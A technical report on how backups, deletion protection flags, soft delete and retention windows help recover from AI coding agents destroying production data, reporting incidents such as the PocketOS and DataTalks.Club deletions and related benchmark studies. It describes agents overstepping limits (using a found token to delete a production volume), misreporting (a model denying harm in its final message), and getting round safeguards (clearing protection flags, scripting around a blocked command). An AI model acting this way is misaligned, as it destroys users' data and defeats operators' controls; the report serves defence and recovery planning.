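# Backups, deletion protection and recoverability as backstops against AI agent mistakes

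## What recovery means when an AI agent can change production systems

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands or calling tools, often many in a row, using each result to choose the next step. Software teams use agents for a growing share of operations work, such as deleting stale branches, rolling back releases, clearing out old files and changing databases. Some of this work touches production, the live systems and data that users depend on. A mistake there can erase customer records or take a service offline. Recovery means returning the system to its state before the mistake, for example by restoring a database from a copy, cancelling a deletion before it becomes final, or reinstalling the previous version of a program.

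In a typical accident, an agent deletes the wrong data using credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) that a person gave it or left within its reach. No attacker or broken software is involved. For example, a person asks the agent to clean up the old test database, two databases fit that description, and the agent picks the wrong one. Its command is valid and succeeds because the principal, meaning the identity whose credentials the agent carries, has permission to delete. Companies have lost data in roughly this way. An agent working on a staging task at PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses, deleted the production database along with its volume-level backups. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code removed the production systems of DataTalks.Club, an online course community.

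*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a near miss on a team where three developers had switched off their AI agents' approval prompts because the prompts slowed them down. The agents' working environments also held credentials for the production database. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran DROP TABLE, the command that deletes a database table, against production. Nobody lost anything, because both were scratch tables that the developers had just made and meant to rebuild. But no control distinguished a scratch table from a critical one. This is a single anonymised account from a security vendor, and it doesn't show how common such set-ups are.

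### Copies, replicas and two measures of loss

An agent can destroy data by sending a command to the database itself or by deleting the whole database server through the control plane, the interface that people and programs use to create, change and delete infrastructure. In either case, what data remains depends on the copies kept of it.

A backup is a copy kept so that an organisation can return to an earlier state. A snapshot is a copy of a disk, volume or database as it stood at one moment, and whether it can serve as a backup depends on where it is stored and who can delete it. A replica is a second, live database that receives each change from the first, usually within moments. It can take over if a machine fails, but it doesn't protect against a mistaken deletion, because replication copies the deletion too. *Data Integrity*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, warns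 that corruption also spreads quickly to replicas. Backups avoid this because they lag behind the main database and are stored separately. According to O'Reilly's *Engineering for Data Durability*, an operational error in the main database "probably won't impact your backups". That is less certain when an agent's credentials reach both, because the agent could damage the backups as well.

The lag results in lost work and downtime, and an organisation sets a target for how much of each it will accept. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the maximum amount of recent work, measured in time, that it accepts losing. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest it accepts waiting for service to return.

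Suppose an online shop copies its database every night at 02:00 and takes about 40 orders an hour. Its RPO is one hour and its RTO is four hours. At 14:00 an agent drops the orders table. Someone notices at 14:20 and starts a restore that takes three hours, so the shop is running again at 17:20. The outage of three hours and twenty minutes is within the RTO. But the restored table ends at 02:00, so twelve hours of orders, about 480, are missing, and the shop has exceeded its RPO by eleven hours. Copying the database more often would have saved orders that a faster restore could not.

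Database engineers have long used these measures. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that researchers who study the stored memory of AI agents mostly have not, and that they seldom demonstrate the recoverability they claim.

### Stopping an action and reversing it

Preventive controls stop an action before it takes effect. They include instructions in a prompt, permissions, approval prompts and isolated test environments. Deletion protection, a setting that makes a platform reject delete requests until someone turns it off, is also preventive. People tend to list it with backups, but it keeps no copy of the data to restore from. Recovery controls reverse an action's effects after it happens. Backups are the clearest example, and another is soft delete, which hides an item for a fixed period before erasing it.

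Preventive controls differ considerably in strength, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes those that instruct an agent from those that limit its authority. A warning in the prompt leaves the agent's credentials, network routes and file permissions unchanged, and these determine how much one mistake can affect. Jarmak recommends read-only access by default, with write access granted briefly for one named action on one target. Jarmak acknowledges that the direct evidence for this advice is limited to two practitioners' accounts. However, the reasoning doesn't depend much on the number of accounts, because an agent can't delete a database with a credential that doesn't permit deletion, however it understands its instructions.

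If everyone followed that advice perfectly, recovery would matter much less. But some tasks require agents to write to production, and the outcome then depends on whether they write to the right place.

### What prevention lets through

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstep when their own judgement is the only check. The study used 69 routine operations tasks, each modelled on a documented incident, a published vulnerability or the known behaviour of a tool, and 32 versions of the instruction for each task, giving 2,208 prompts. The versions vary in how clearly they state the action (four levels), how uniquely they identify the target (four levels), and whether the operation affects a contained system or a shared or production one (two levels). The environment and the correct action stay fixed. Each agent worked in an isolated container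 with approval prompts off, and a program compared the state before and after to see whether the agent had touched a wrong object or done more than the task required.

Across five combinations of agent product and model, the agent crossed at least one of those boundaries in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. In many runs the agent took no action, often because it stopped to ask a question, so the share of all runs is lower, at 27.0% to 46.3%. How the target was named made the largest difference. Agents hit a wrong object in 9.6% of acting runs when the target was identified by a full, unique name, and in 75.1% when it was identified by a phrase like "the old one". The stakes barely affected whether agents acted, which they did in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production ones.

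That last pair of numbers matters most for recovery. These agents did not become more careful as the possible damage grew, so the results give an organisation no reason to leave the worst cases to their judgement and keep backups only for the small ones. The headline rates need more caution because nearly all the prompts are vague by design, a violation may be no worse than clearing the wrong cache, and two of the three models (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini) are small, cheap ones. The benchmark shows how agents respond to ambiguous orders but does not measure how often people give them.

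*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, a framework that rebuilds reported accidents offline with synthetic data. It pairs each one with a matched control that lacks only the hazard the report blames. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. In the rebuilt version, the project's tests share a database with the live site, so an agent that runs them to check its work wipes production records. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database. Models attempt the task in both versions, and code checks the final state for harm.

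In 108 replications of 96 incidents, five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard present, and in at most 1% of control sessions. This gap is good evidence that the hazards, rather than the tasks themselves, cause most of the harm.

Those sessions ran in a simple agent program that the researchers wrote. As a check, they also ran ten destructive incidents on two shipped products, OpenAI's Codex CLI with the model GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each product ran three sessions per incident, unattended and without approval prompts. One deletion recurred in all three sessions with each product. In that incident, a user's documents had moved to Apple's iCloud storage, leaving only empty placeholder files on the computer, and the agent copied the placeholders to a new folder and then deleted the originals.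 Neither product caused harm in its 27 sessions on the other nine incidents or in its 30 control sessions.

This is partly good news. In the Replit replication, both products asked for permission before going further. But each incident had only three sessions, and by the usual 95% interval, no harm in three sessions is compatible with a true rate as high as 56%. The mistake that recurred is also hard to prevent, because the agents had a legitimate task and the hazard could pass the check that the user had asked for. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, no longer made this mistake, but it still caused harm in 12% of incident sessions across the 63 replications on which the team could test it.

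Checks outside the model did better. When a simulated user approved only what the task called for, none of the five models caused harm in 27 sessions each, although GPT-5.6-luna finished its task in only 7 of its 27. Real users are probably less selective. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that people approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic gives approval fatigue as one reason for offering a mode with fewer prompts. Allowlists, spending caps and narrow credentials kept harm to between 3 and 7 sessions out of about 150 per model. When Wang and colleagues changed the form of the harmful action so that the check no longer recognised it, harm rose to between 7 and 30 sessions out of about 70.

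Some mistakes are also likely to get past tests and rules, because every test and rule relies on assumptions about the environment in which the software will run. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that in a changing world nobody can certify that these assumptions omit nothing important. They advise engineers to assume that isolation can fail and to limit the impact in advance, including through tested rollback.

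### Undo for operators

Brown and Patterson raised the same idea about human operators two decades earlier in *Undo for Operators* (2003). They cited studies that attributed roughly 20% to 50% of system outages to operator error. They proposed giving the people who run large systems an undo function like the one in a word processor, and built an e-mail server with this function to show that it could work.

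The method has three steps. Rewind returns the whole system, including the operating system, to a snapshot from before the damage. Repair lets the operator change anything that needs changing. Replay then repeats everything users did after the snapshot. An ordinary restore from backup has no replay step, so it loses the work done since the backup. To make replay possible, a program in front of the mail server records each request as an intention ("delete the message with this identifier") rather than as changed bytes on a disk, so the repaired server can process the request afresh.

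Brown and Patterson tested the server with 10,000 simulated users and half an hour of peak traffic. Rewinding took just under ten minutes, mostly because they wanted to be able to reverse the rewind itself. The storage system's own restore, which can't be reversed, took eight seconds. Replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as the requests had first arrived, so the half hour took about 23 minutes. At that load, each hour before someone notices the damage adds about 45 minutes to the repair. One 120-gigabyte disk could hold three weeks of the log. They measured only the system's performance and left the question of whether operators would do better with it to later work.

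The hardest problem was handling effects outside the server. If the operator repairs a spam filter, and on replay the filter removes a message that its recipient has already read, restoring a snapshot does not change what the recipient knows. Brown and Patterson compensated for such changes, for instance with a note explaining them. They also delayed the final notice that a message had failed to arrive, typically for four hours, so that an operator could still correct the mistake behind it.

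### Five conditions for recovery

An agent with production credentials can do the same damage as Brown and Patterson's operator. Reversing that damage requires five conditions to hold at once. If each held nine times in ten, independently of the others, recovery would succeed about six times in ten.

1. Someone or something captured the earlier state. A table that an agent creates in the morning and deletes in the afternoon appears in no nightly backup. The same goes for a disk that nobody added to the schedule.

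2. The copy survived the same action. People often say that backups will still be there when permissions fail. That holds only if the permission that failed was not also the one guarding the backups. In the experiments of *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), restoration after an attack that also destroyed the agent's backups worked only from storage that the compromised agent could not reach.

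3. Someone noticed the damage before the copy expired. The detection delay, from the damage to its discovery, has to be shorter than the retention window, the time for which the organisation keeps a copy. A missing table announces itself within minutes. Wrong prices in one row out of fifty may not. If the shop in the example keeps seven nightly copies and finds such an error on the tenth day, every copy it still has contains the error. The agent's own account is little help here: Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

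4. The restore works, and in acceptable time. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* recommends judging a restore by the integrity of the data as well as by RPO and RTO, and testing the whole application on the restored data. Having a mechanism is some way from having a recovery. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 public reports of people using the recovery features of agent tools, and only 19 described a full recovery. People may well write more readily about failures, so the true rate could be better than that.

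5. The harm lies in state that someone can restore. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues catalogued, 62 involved no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases, and for those a good copy could in principle have been enough. Another 10 were disclosures of data. A backup can put back a deleted customer list, but it can't make the people who have read a leaked one forget it.

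## Deletion protection flags and what they do not cover

Deletion protection guards against accidents in which an agent has permission to delete but picks the wrong target.

Suppose an agent tries to delete a virtual server on EC2, Amazon Web Services' server rental service, and its credentials allow it to do so. EC2 will still reject the request if someone has set the server's DisableApiTermination attribute, and the server will keep running. A user posted the resulting error message in *Disable_api_termination not honored on destroy of AWS EC2 instance*, a thread on the forum of the software company HashiCorp. The message names the server and ends with "Modify its 'disableApiTermination' instance attribute and try again." Deleting the server then takes two more requests, one to clear the attribute and one to repeat the deletion.

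Without the flag, the first request would have been irreversible. AWS's *Change instance initiated shutdown behavior* warns that nobody can recover a terminated server, and that termination also deletes any attached disks configured to be deleted with it.

### Checks in the platform and checks in the tool

EC2's flag is off by default, according to AWS's *Change instance termination protection*. RDS, AWS's managed database service, has a similar flag. AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* states that this flag is on by default for databases created in the web console. It is off by default for databases created with Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for building infrastructure from text files, according to a copy of the documentation hosted by OpenFabr. The console also requires people to type "delete me" before it deletes a database, while the command-line tool requires only the right options. Agents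 mostly work through commands and files, so they tend to use the routes with fewer safeguards.

CloudFormation, AWS's tool for building infrastructure from templates, manages resources in groups called stacks. AWS's *Protect CloudFormation stacks from being deleted* describes a flag that, when enabled, makes an attempt to delete a stack fail and leaves it unchanged. This flag is also off by default.

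In Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, an administrator can lock a resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription, and everything inside inherits the lock, including resources added later. Microsoft's *Lock your Azure resources to protect your infrastructure* distinguishes a CanNotDelete lock, which blocks deletion but allows changes, from a ReadOnly lock, which blocks both. Either lock overrides every user's permissions.

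The cloud provider enforces all of these, so they apply whichever program sends the request. Terraform's prevent_destroy rule, however, is enforced only by Terraform, on the machine where it runs. Terraform works from configuration files, which list the resources that should exist, and a state file, which lists the real resources it manages. "terraform plan" compares the two and lists the changes needed to make the real resources match the configuration. "terraform apply" makes those changes, and "terraform destroy" deletes every resource listed in the state file.

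If an engineer adds `prevent_destroy` to a resource's entry in the configuration, Terraform rejects any plan that would destroy that resource, according to HashiCorp's *Terraform lifecycle reference*. This includes plans that would destroy and replace a database because Terraform can't make a change in place. The cloud platform has no record of the rule, so an agent that deletes the same database with AWS's command-line tool bypasses it without any error.

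A tool can also undo a flag that the platform enforces. The user in the HashiCorp thread had protected an EC2 server and could not terminate it from the console or the command-line tool, but Terraform destroyed it in 51 seconds. Since EC2 rejects termination while the flag is on, Terraform must have cleared the flag first. A reply explained that some users expected the setting to stop Terraform, while others expected it to stop every tool except Terraform. Terraform's AWS plug-in changed in August 2025 and now refuses to destroy a protected server unless the configuration contains an explicit override, but older versions still behave as before.

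### Deletions that a flag does not stop

The largest gap in deletion protection flags is that they do not protect the data itself. A flag on a database server covers requests to the control plane, but not SQL commands such as DROP TABLE and DELETE (which removes rows), which reach the database over an ordinary connection. Deletion protection on the production database would have made no difference in the near miss that Salomon and colleagues reported. Microsoft states that a ReadOnly lock on a database server still lets users create, update and delete the data in it. Azure has two commands for deleting a file share (a shared folder in cloud storage), and a lock blocks only the one that goes through the control plane. Flags also do not stop an agent from overwriting data, for example by setting every price in a table to zero, because overwriting does not involve a request to the platform to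 delete anything.

Even in the control plane, a flag blocks only particular requests, and a protected resource can still be deleted in other ways. EC2's flag doesn't protect a server that is set to terminate on shutdown if someone shuts it down from its own operating system. It also doesn't stop Auto Scaling, the service that adds and removes servers as demand changes, so an agent could lose a protected server by reducing the size of the server's group. CloudFormation blocks direct deletion of a nested stack (a stack inside another) if the outer stack has protection, but it deletes the nested stack if an update to the outer stack leaves it out.

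Terraform's prevent_destroy rule has a similar gap, and an agent could easily bypass the rule by accident. Terraform doesn't copy the rule into the state file, so it lasts only as long as the resource's entry in the configuration. If an agent tidying the files removes the entry for an old-looking database, it also removes the protection. At the next apply, Terraform deletes the database because it is in the state but no longer in the configuration. RDS's own flag would still block this deletion, which is a good reason to use both.

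A deletion request can partly succeed even when it returns an error. If one request names EC2 servers in several availability zones (separate sites within a region) and one server is protected, AWS reports that the request failed. It terminates none of the named servers in the protected server's zone, but it does terminate those in zones where none of the named servers is protected. An agent that relied on the error message could wrongly report that it had deleted nothing. In Azure, by contrast, a lock on one resource blocks the deletion of the whole group that contains it.

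Locks can also interfere with recovery. Azure Backup keeps at most 18 restore points for a virtual machine and deletes old ones to make room. If someone puts a CanNotDelete lock on the resource group that the service created for the restore points, the service can't delete the old ones, and new backups fail.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

DataTalks.Club had neither RDS deletion protection nor prevent_destroy on its database when Claude Code deleted its production systems on 26 February 2026. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, gives a detailed account, and he added to it in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

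Grigorev was moving a new project's website to AWS. He decided to add it to the Terraform setup that already ran DataTalks.Club's course platform, although Claude advised him to keep the two separate. He expected sharing the setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

At about 22:00 Grigorev had the agent run Terraform on a new computer. He thought the state file was in shared online storage, but it was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing platform and began to build everything again. The long list of new resources made him suspicious, so he stopped the run. Terraform had already created some duplicates, and he told the agent to find these with AWS's command-line tool and delete only them.

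Meanwhile, Grigorev archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, including the state file, and transferred it. He pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the new state file with the older one that listed production, and Grigorev didn't notice.

Some of the duplicates were awkward to delete one by one. The agent said it would use "terraform destroy" instead, because Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. That would have been reasonable with the state file it started with. Grigorev found the argument logical and let it proceed. At about 23:00 the command deleted the database, the application servers, the load balancers and the private network around them.

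He stayed calm at first, because RDS made a backup every night at 02:00. The event log showed that the latest backup had run, but that snapshot and all the others were gone. Around midnight he upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill, and support staff replied within about 40 minutes. They found a snapshot that his console didn't show.

AWS made it available again the following night, about 24 hours after the deletion. The restored table of course answers alone held 1,943,200 rows. If the copy was the one from 02:00, it was 21 hours old when the agent deleted the original. Grigorev doesn't report whether he lost any of that day's submissions.

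Either form of protection would probably have saved the database. With deletion protection on, RDS would have rejected the delete request, although Terraform could still have removed the servers and load balancers. If the configuration had included prevent_destroy, Terraform would have rejected the whole plan. The configuration on the new computer evidently described the platform, since Terraform had just tried to build it again.

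However, the same configuration would also have protected any duplicate database it created from deletion. The agent could then have been blocked from deleting a duplicate during a legitimate clean-up and switched the protection off as part of the job.

### What deleting an RDS database removes

Grigorev told Rootly that when someone deletes a managed database on AWS, its backups are deleted too. By default, this is true of RDS's automated backups, which consist of regular snapshots and a log of the changes between them. Manual snapshots survive, as does the final snapshot that RDS can take just before it deletes the database. The table combines the rules in AWS's user guide with those in *DeleteDBInstance*, AWS's technical reference for the delete request.

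| Copy | Default when someone deletes the database | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Automated backups in the same region | RDS deletes them immediately | The request can ask RDS to retain them |
| Automated backups copied to another region | RDS keeps them | None stated |
| Manual snapshots | RDS keeps them | None stated |
| Final snapshot | RDS takes one before deleting | The request can skip it |

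In November 2018, AWS added an option to retain automated backups after a database is deleted (*Amazon RDS Automated Backups Can Now Be Retained After Database Deletion*, 2018). Terraform deletes these backups with the database unless configured to keep them. In GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*, an engineer calls this default surprising and proposes changing it in GitLab's deployment tool. The engineer warns that people who thought they had backups would find out they did not "in the worst way at the worst time".

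Retained backups expire on the schedule that applied when someone deleted the database, so a seven-day retention window leaves at most a week to act. AWS's *Retaining automated backups* also notes that a separate request can delete them early, and an agent with broad rights could send that request. A final snapshot doesn't expire, so AWS recommends taking one even when you retain automated backups.

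RDS takes a final snapshot by default, but Grigorev's database was deleted without one. AWS support told him that the request had clearly asked for everything to be deleted, so it must have skipped the snapshot. In Terraform, a line in the configuration controls this, and he may have set it long before the accident. RDS will delete a database in a failed state only if the final snapshot is skipped. An agent that tries to repair a broken database by deleting and rebuilding it therefore has no final snapshot to fall back on when the data is already in doubt.

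When someone deletes the main database, RDS turns each replica in the same region into an independent database, so a replica can help here, unlike after a DROP TABLE. But "terraform destroy" would delete the replicas too if the state file lists them.

AWS's pages conflict on whether automated backups survive a deletion. *How do I delete Amazon RDS resources?* states that RDS keeps them for their retention period. The technical reference lists immediate removal as the default, which fits what happened to Grigorev. Anyone who relies on these backups should explicitly set the option to keep them.

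The other disagreement is about whether deleted backups can be recovered. The technical reference says they can't, but the user guide tells customers who have deleted a database by mistake to contact support immediately, because recovery might be possible for up to six days. Most likely, customers can't recover the backups themselves but AWS staff sometimes can, as they did for Grigorev. But AWS doesn't promise recovery, and an organisation can't test this route in advance or base an RTO on it. The organisation also has to notice the deletion within six days. Grigorev noticed almost at once because a live website went down, but a deleted archive that someone opens once a quarter would probably be lost for good.

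### What the extra step is worth

Grigorev has since switched on both prevent_destroy and RDS deletion protection. He acknowledges that anyone can still remove them from the command line, but values the friction they add. For an agent, the amount of friction depends on how the agent responds to an error message.

The error messages explain how to get past the protection. EC2's error names the attribute to change, and AWS's *Troubleshoot instance termination (shutting down)* gives the command. Terraform's error, reproduced in HashiCorp's *Manage resource lifecycle*, suggests disabling prevent_destroy or narrowing the plan. This helps a person who has stopped to think, but if an agent treats the refusal as an obstacle to its task, it can follow the message and get past the protection with one extra command.

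The evidence that agents behave this way is mostly anecdotal. At DataTalks.Club, the agent switched to a more powerful command when it couldn't easily delete some resources. Grigorev also told Rootly about a social media post in which someone had blocked OpenAI's agent Codex from using "rm -rf", the command that deletes a folder and everything in it. Codex reportedly wrote a Python script that did the same thing. The story is second-hand and involves a command filter rather than a deletion flag, but it is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that harm rose when a harmful action took a form their checks didn't recognise.

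The extra step of clearing the flag still has some value, even if the agent can do it. People seldom protect scratch databases, so a refused deletion is a hint that the agent has picked the wrong target, and a careful model may stop and ask. Clearing the flag is also a separate request that a team can require approval for or set an alarm on, which makes the deletion easier to catch than if it took a single request among hundreds.

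Routine work can reduce this value. In *Work around EC2 Termination Protection in Jenkins Pipeline* (2020), an engineer describes a team that turned on EC2's flag and found that Terraform could no longer replace servers during a deployment. The team then let its deployment pipeline, the program that installs new versions, remove the flag automatically. The team reasonably assumed that anyone running a deployment wanted the old server gone, but an agent that can start such a pipeline no longer has to clear the flag itself.

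Deletion protection is much stronger if the agent has permission to delete resources but not to clear the flag. If the agent reads the error message and tries to clear the flag, the platform will refuse that too. CloudFormation makes this separation fairly easy because changing a stack's protection requires its own permission. On Azure, removing a lock requires rights that come with the Owner and User Access Administrator roles and a few specialised ones. The separation is harder on EC2 and RDS because a general "modify" command can change the flag along with many other settings, so an agent with permission to enlarge a database can usually remove its protection as well.

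A team that can divide rights this finely could withhold the right to delete, and often should. The flag is useful when an agent has to delete some things, such as the test databases it creates, but the team's permission rules don't cleanly separate these from production. The team can then set the flag on each production resource it wants to protect.

With that separation in place, deletion protection can still block a deletion when a team has granted the right to delete too widely. It doesn't help if an agent finds an administrator's credentials, because those can clear the flag too. Grigorev told Rootly that for anything serious, an agent working in development should have no access to production. He kept a single AWS account anyway, because he works alone and didn't want the overhead. He relies instead on a nightly copy of the database, stored where neither RDS nor Terraform manages it,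 and a daily test that the automated backup restores.

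## Soft delete and delayed deletion

Deletion protection makes a platform refuse a delete request. With soft delete the request succeeds, but people can still undo it for a while.

A delete request marks a live item as deleted. Ordinary programs then can't use it and usually can't see it in lists, but it stays recoverable until its retention window ends or someone with the right permission removes it early. The platform then purges it, which erases the data permanently. Google's *Soft delete*, a design rule for programming interfaces, gives each deleted item a deletion date and a purge date. It also defines an "undelete" request that makes the item live again.

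Most items marked as deleted can be restored immediately, but some cannot. If someone deletes a bucket (a container for files) in Google Cloud Storage, the bucket must be restored before its files can be. The web console can restore both at once. An agent would more likely use the command-line tool, which restores an empty bucket and needs a second operation to restore the files, according to Google Cloud.

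### Bins, scheduled deletions and versions

Soft delete in Google Cloud Storage works much like a recycle bin, where people can look through deleted items and restore them. It is on by default for nearly all new buckets and keeps deleted files for 7 days. A team can choose any period from 7 to 90 days, or set it to zero to turn the feature off. Nobody can purge a soft-deleted file early, and changing the period affects only later deletions.

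Azure Key Vault, which stores passwords, encryption keys and certificates, keeps deleted items for 90 days by default. A team can choose a shorter period, down to 7 days, but only when it creates the vault. Unlike Google's bin, Key Vault lets users purge an item early if they have a separate permission. A setting called purge protection, which is off by default, blocks all early purges. Once a team turns it on, nobody, including Microsoft, can override it.

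A scheduled deletion sets a date for destroying an item and lets people cancel until then. AWS Key Management Service (KMS) does this for encryption keys, because destroying a key usually makes everything encrypted with it unreadable. The wait is 30 days by default and at least 7. The key doesn't work during the wait, so a program that still needs it fails while there is time to cancel, and teams can set an alarm on attempts to use it. These warnings may come late, because many AWS services encrypt data with a secondary key that the main key protects, and they can run for some time before they need the main key again.

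S3, AWS's file storage service, offers object versioning, which keeps earlier versions of each file. *How S3 Versioning works* explains that, with versioning on, a plain delete request leaves the data in place and adds a delete marker, which becomes the current version. Requests for the file then return a "not found" error. If the team later suspends versioning, files written after that have no history, and a plain delete removes them permanently.

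Deleting a versioned file's delete marker restores the file. This request differs from one that permanently erases a version only in the version identifier. An agent trying to repair its own mistake could therefore make the loss permanent by naming the wrong version.

| Mechanism | Default window | Allowed range | Permanent deletion before the window ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Storage soft delete | 7 days | 7 to 90 days, or off | Not possible |
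| Azure Key Vault soft delete | 90 days | 7 to 90 days | Possible with purge permission, unless purge protection is on |
| AWS KMS scheduled key deletion | 30 days | 7 to 30 days | Not possible |
| S3 versioning | None, and a team has to turn versioning on | No fixed limit | Possible with permission to delete versions |

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS kept its production database on a volume (a virtual disk) at the hosting company Railway. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that volume with a single request. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted the fullest account from the customer's side the next day, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

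By Crane's account, the agent was doing routine work in staging when it ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. The agent used it to call volumeDelete, a command in Railway's API, and the deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked why, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour after the fact is weak evidence, but this one fits the events.

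Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's on the main point, that the API carried out the request immediately with no way to undo it. Railway's dashboard delayed the same action by 48 hours, so a person who clicked the delete button by mistake would have had time to reverse it.

Railway's staff already knew about this difference. On 13 April, a customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had called volumeDelete on the wrong volume and lost production data. An employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard and that deletions through the API were permanent.

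The two accounts of PocketOS differ on the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored them on the same volume, so they disappeared with it, and he quoted Railway's documentation in support. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard. He added that Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters, whether or not a customer has set up backups.

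More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Meanwhile, he had restored a three-month-old copy. He spent Saturday helping car-rental firms work out from payment records, calendars and e-mails who was coming to collect a car. Businesses that had joined in those three months were still paying PocketOS but were missing from its database. The newer data was later recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of 27 April, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the recovery time at two days.

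So Crane was wrong that the backups were beyond recovery, though that was reasonable given what he could see. Abdelwahab doesn't explain whether Railway used the volume's own backups or the off-site copies. Counting on the same result again would be unwise, since antjanlaban had asked for any infrastructure snapshot eleven days earlier and the employee offered none.

The accounts also conflict on access. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but the token involved had the widest scope available. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Most of the scopes he lists limit where a token works but not what it can do there, so a token for managing production domains might still have been able to delete the production volume.

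Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026), and it now delays the deletion of the backups too. This would have been enough for PocketOS, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes.

### How long the window has to be

Other mistakes take longer to notice. Suppose an agent deletes a volume at 18:00 on a Friday and someone discovers it at 09:00 on Monday. That is 63 hours later, and a 48-hour restoration window would have closed at 18:00 on Sunday. If Monday is a public holiday, the delay grows to 87 hours. Railway e-mails the customer a restoration link when it schedules a deletion, which helps if someone reads it over the weekend.

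The soft-delete window also has to leave time for the restore. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* estimates that Cloud Storage restores about 10 million files an hour, so restoring a billion files takes about 100 hours. With the default window of 168 hours, an organisation that loses a billion files has about 68 hours to notice, five more than the ordinary weekend in the example. Google Cloud advises a longer window for very large buckets.

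The best available figure for detection delays comes from *Data Integrity*, a book chapter by Google's reliability engineers. In their experience, people report or detect most data integrity problems and account hijackings within 60 days, so the engineers see little reason to keep deleted data longer. The figure comes from products with very many users, who tend to notice when their e-mail disappears, so it may be too short for data that people rarely open. The engineers also reviewed 19 recovery efforts at Google, and in the hardest ones nobody discovered the loss until weeks or months after the faulty software was released.

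By that standard, 48 hours and 7 days are both very short. Either is long enough to catch a deletion that takes a website down, but for less noticeable deletions, a team that can choose 30 days or more probably should.

### Ways past the window

A recovery window offers little protection if the agent can also permanently delete data. In April 2022 a team at Atlassian, which makes the project-management tool Jira, ran a script to remove an old app from customers' sites. Another team had supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of the app's, and within 23 minutes the script had deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers. Restoring them took up to 14 days, although no customer lost more than five minutes of data, according to Atlassian's review (2022). The company's chief technology officer, quoted by TechRadar, said the script offered both recoverable and permanent deletion, and that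 Atlassian needed the permanent option for legal compliance. No AI was involved, but an agent using the same script could easily make the same mistake.

Atlassian promised soft deletes across all its systems, and by that November it had cut the number of services that could delete anything. A passage added to Google's design rule in April 2026 requires a separate permission for permanent deletion. As with deletion flags, this helps only if the account the agent runs under lacks that permission. On Azure, a subscription owner can purge a vault unless purge protection is on, and so can an agent using the owner's account.

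Some permissions give the same power indirectly. According to Google Cloud, nobody can purge a soft-deleted file, but anyone allowed to update a bucket's settings can set its retention window to zero. The change takes effect within 30 seconds, and files deleted after that are permanently deleted at once. An agent told to reduce storage costs might make this change in good faith. AWS allows tighter control over encryption keys, because a permission rule can limit which waiting periods a principal may choose when scheduling a key's deletion. A team could let an agent schedule a deletion, but only with the full 30-day waiting period.

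As PocketOS found, the rules can also depend on which interface the request goes through. Google's engineers found that the worst sudden deletions came from developers working on deletion code in a system they didn't know well. They recommend building soft delete into the storage interface so that new code can't bypass it by accident. This advice suits agents particularly well because they often write new code for systems they have only just encountered. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* (2026) describes one such design. The company makes image-recognition tools, and its customers can delete and restore from the dashboard, the API and the command line, with controls on who may do each.

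Delayed deletion doesn't protect against losses that the platform doesn't treat as deletions. In May 2026, a Railway customer accidentally replaced a database volume and asked for help (muckenhammer-create, 2026, *Production Data Loss*). The customer was told that a deleted volume stays recoverable for 48 hours, but that after a wipe there was "no path forward". A wiped volume still exists, so the platform has no deletion to delay. The same applies when an agent empties a table inside a database. By contrast, Google Cloud Storage and S3 versioning keep a file's old contents when someone overwrites it. Google's engineers warn of the opposite gap in some revision histories, which preserve every edit to an item but disappear when someone deletes the item.

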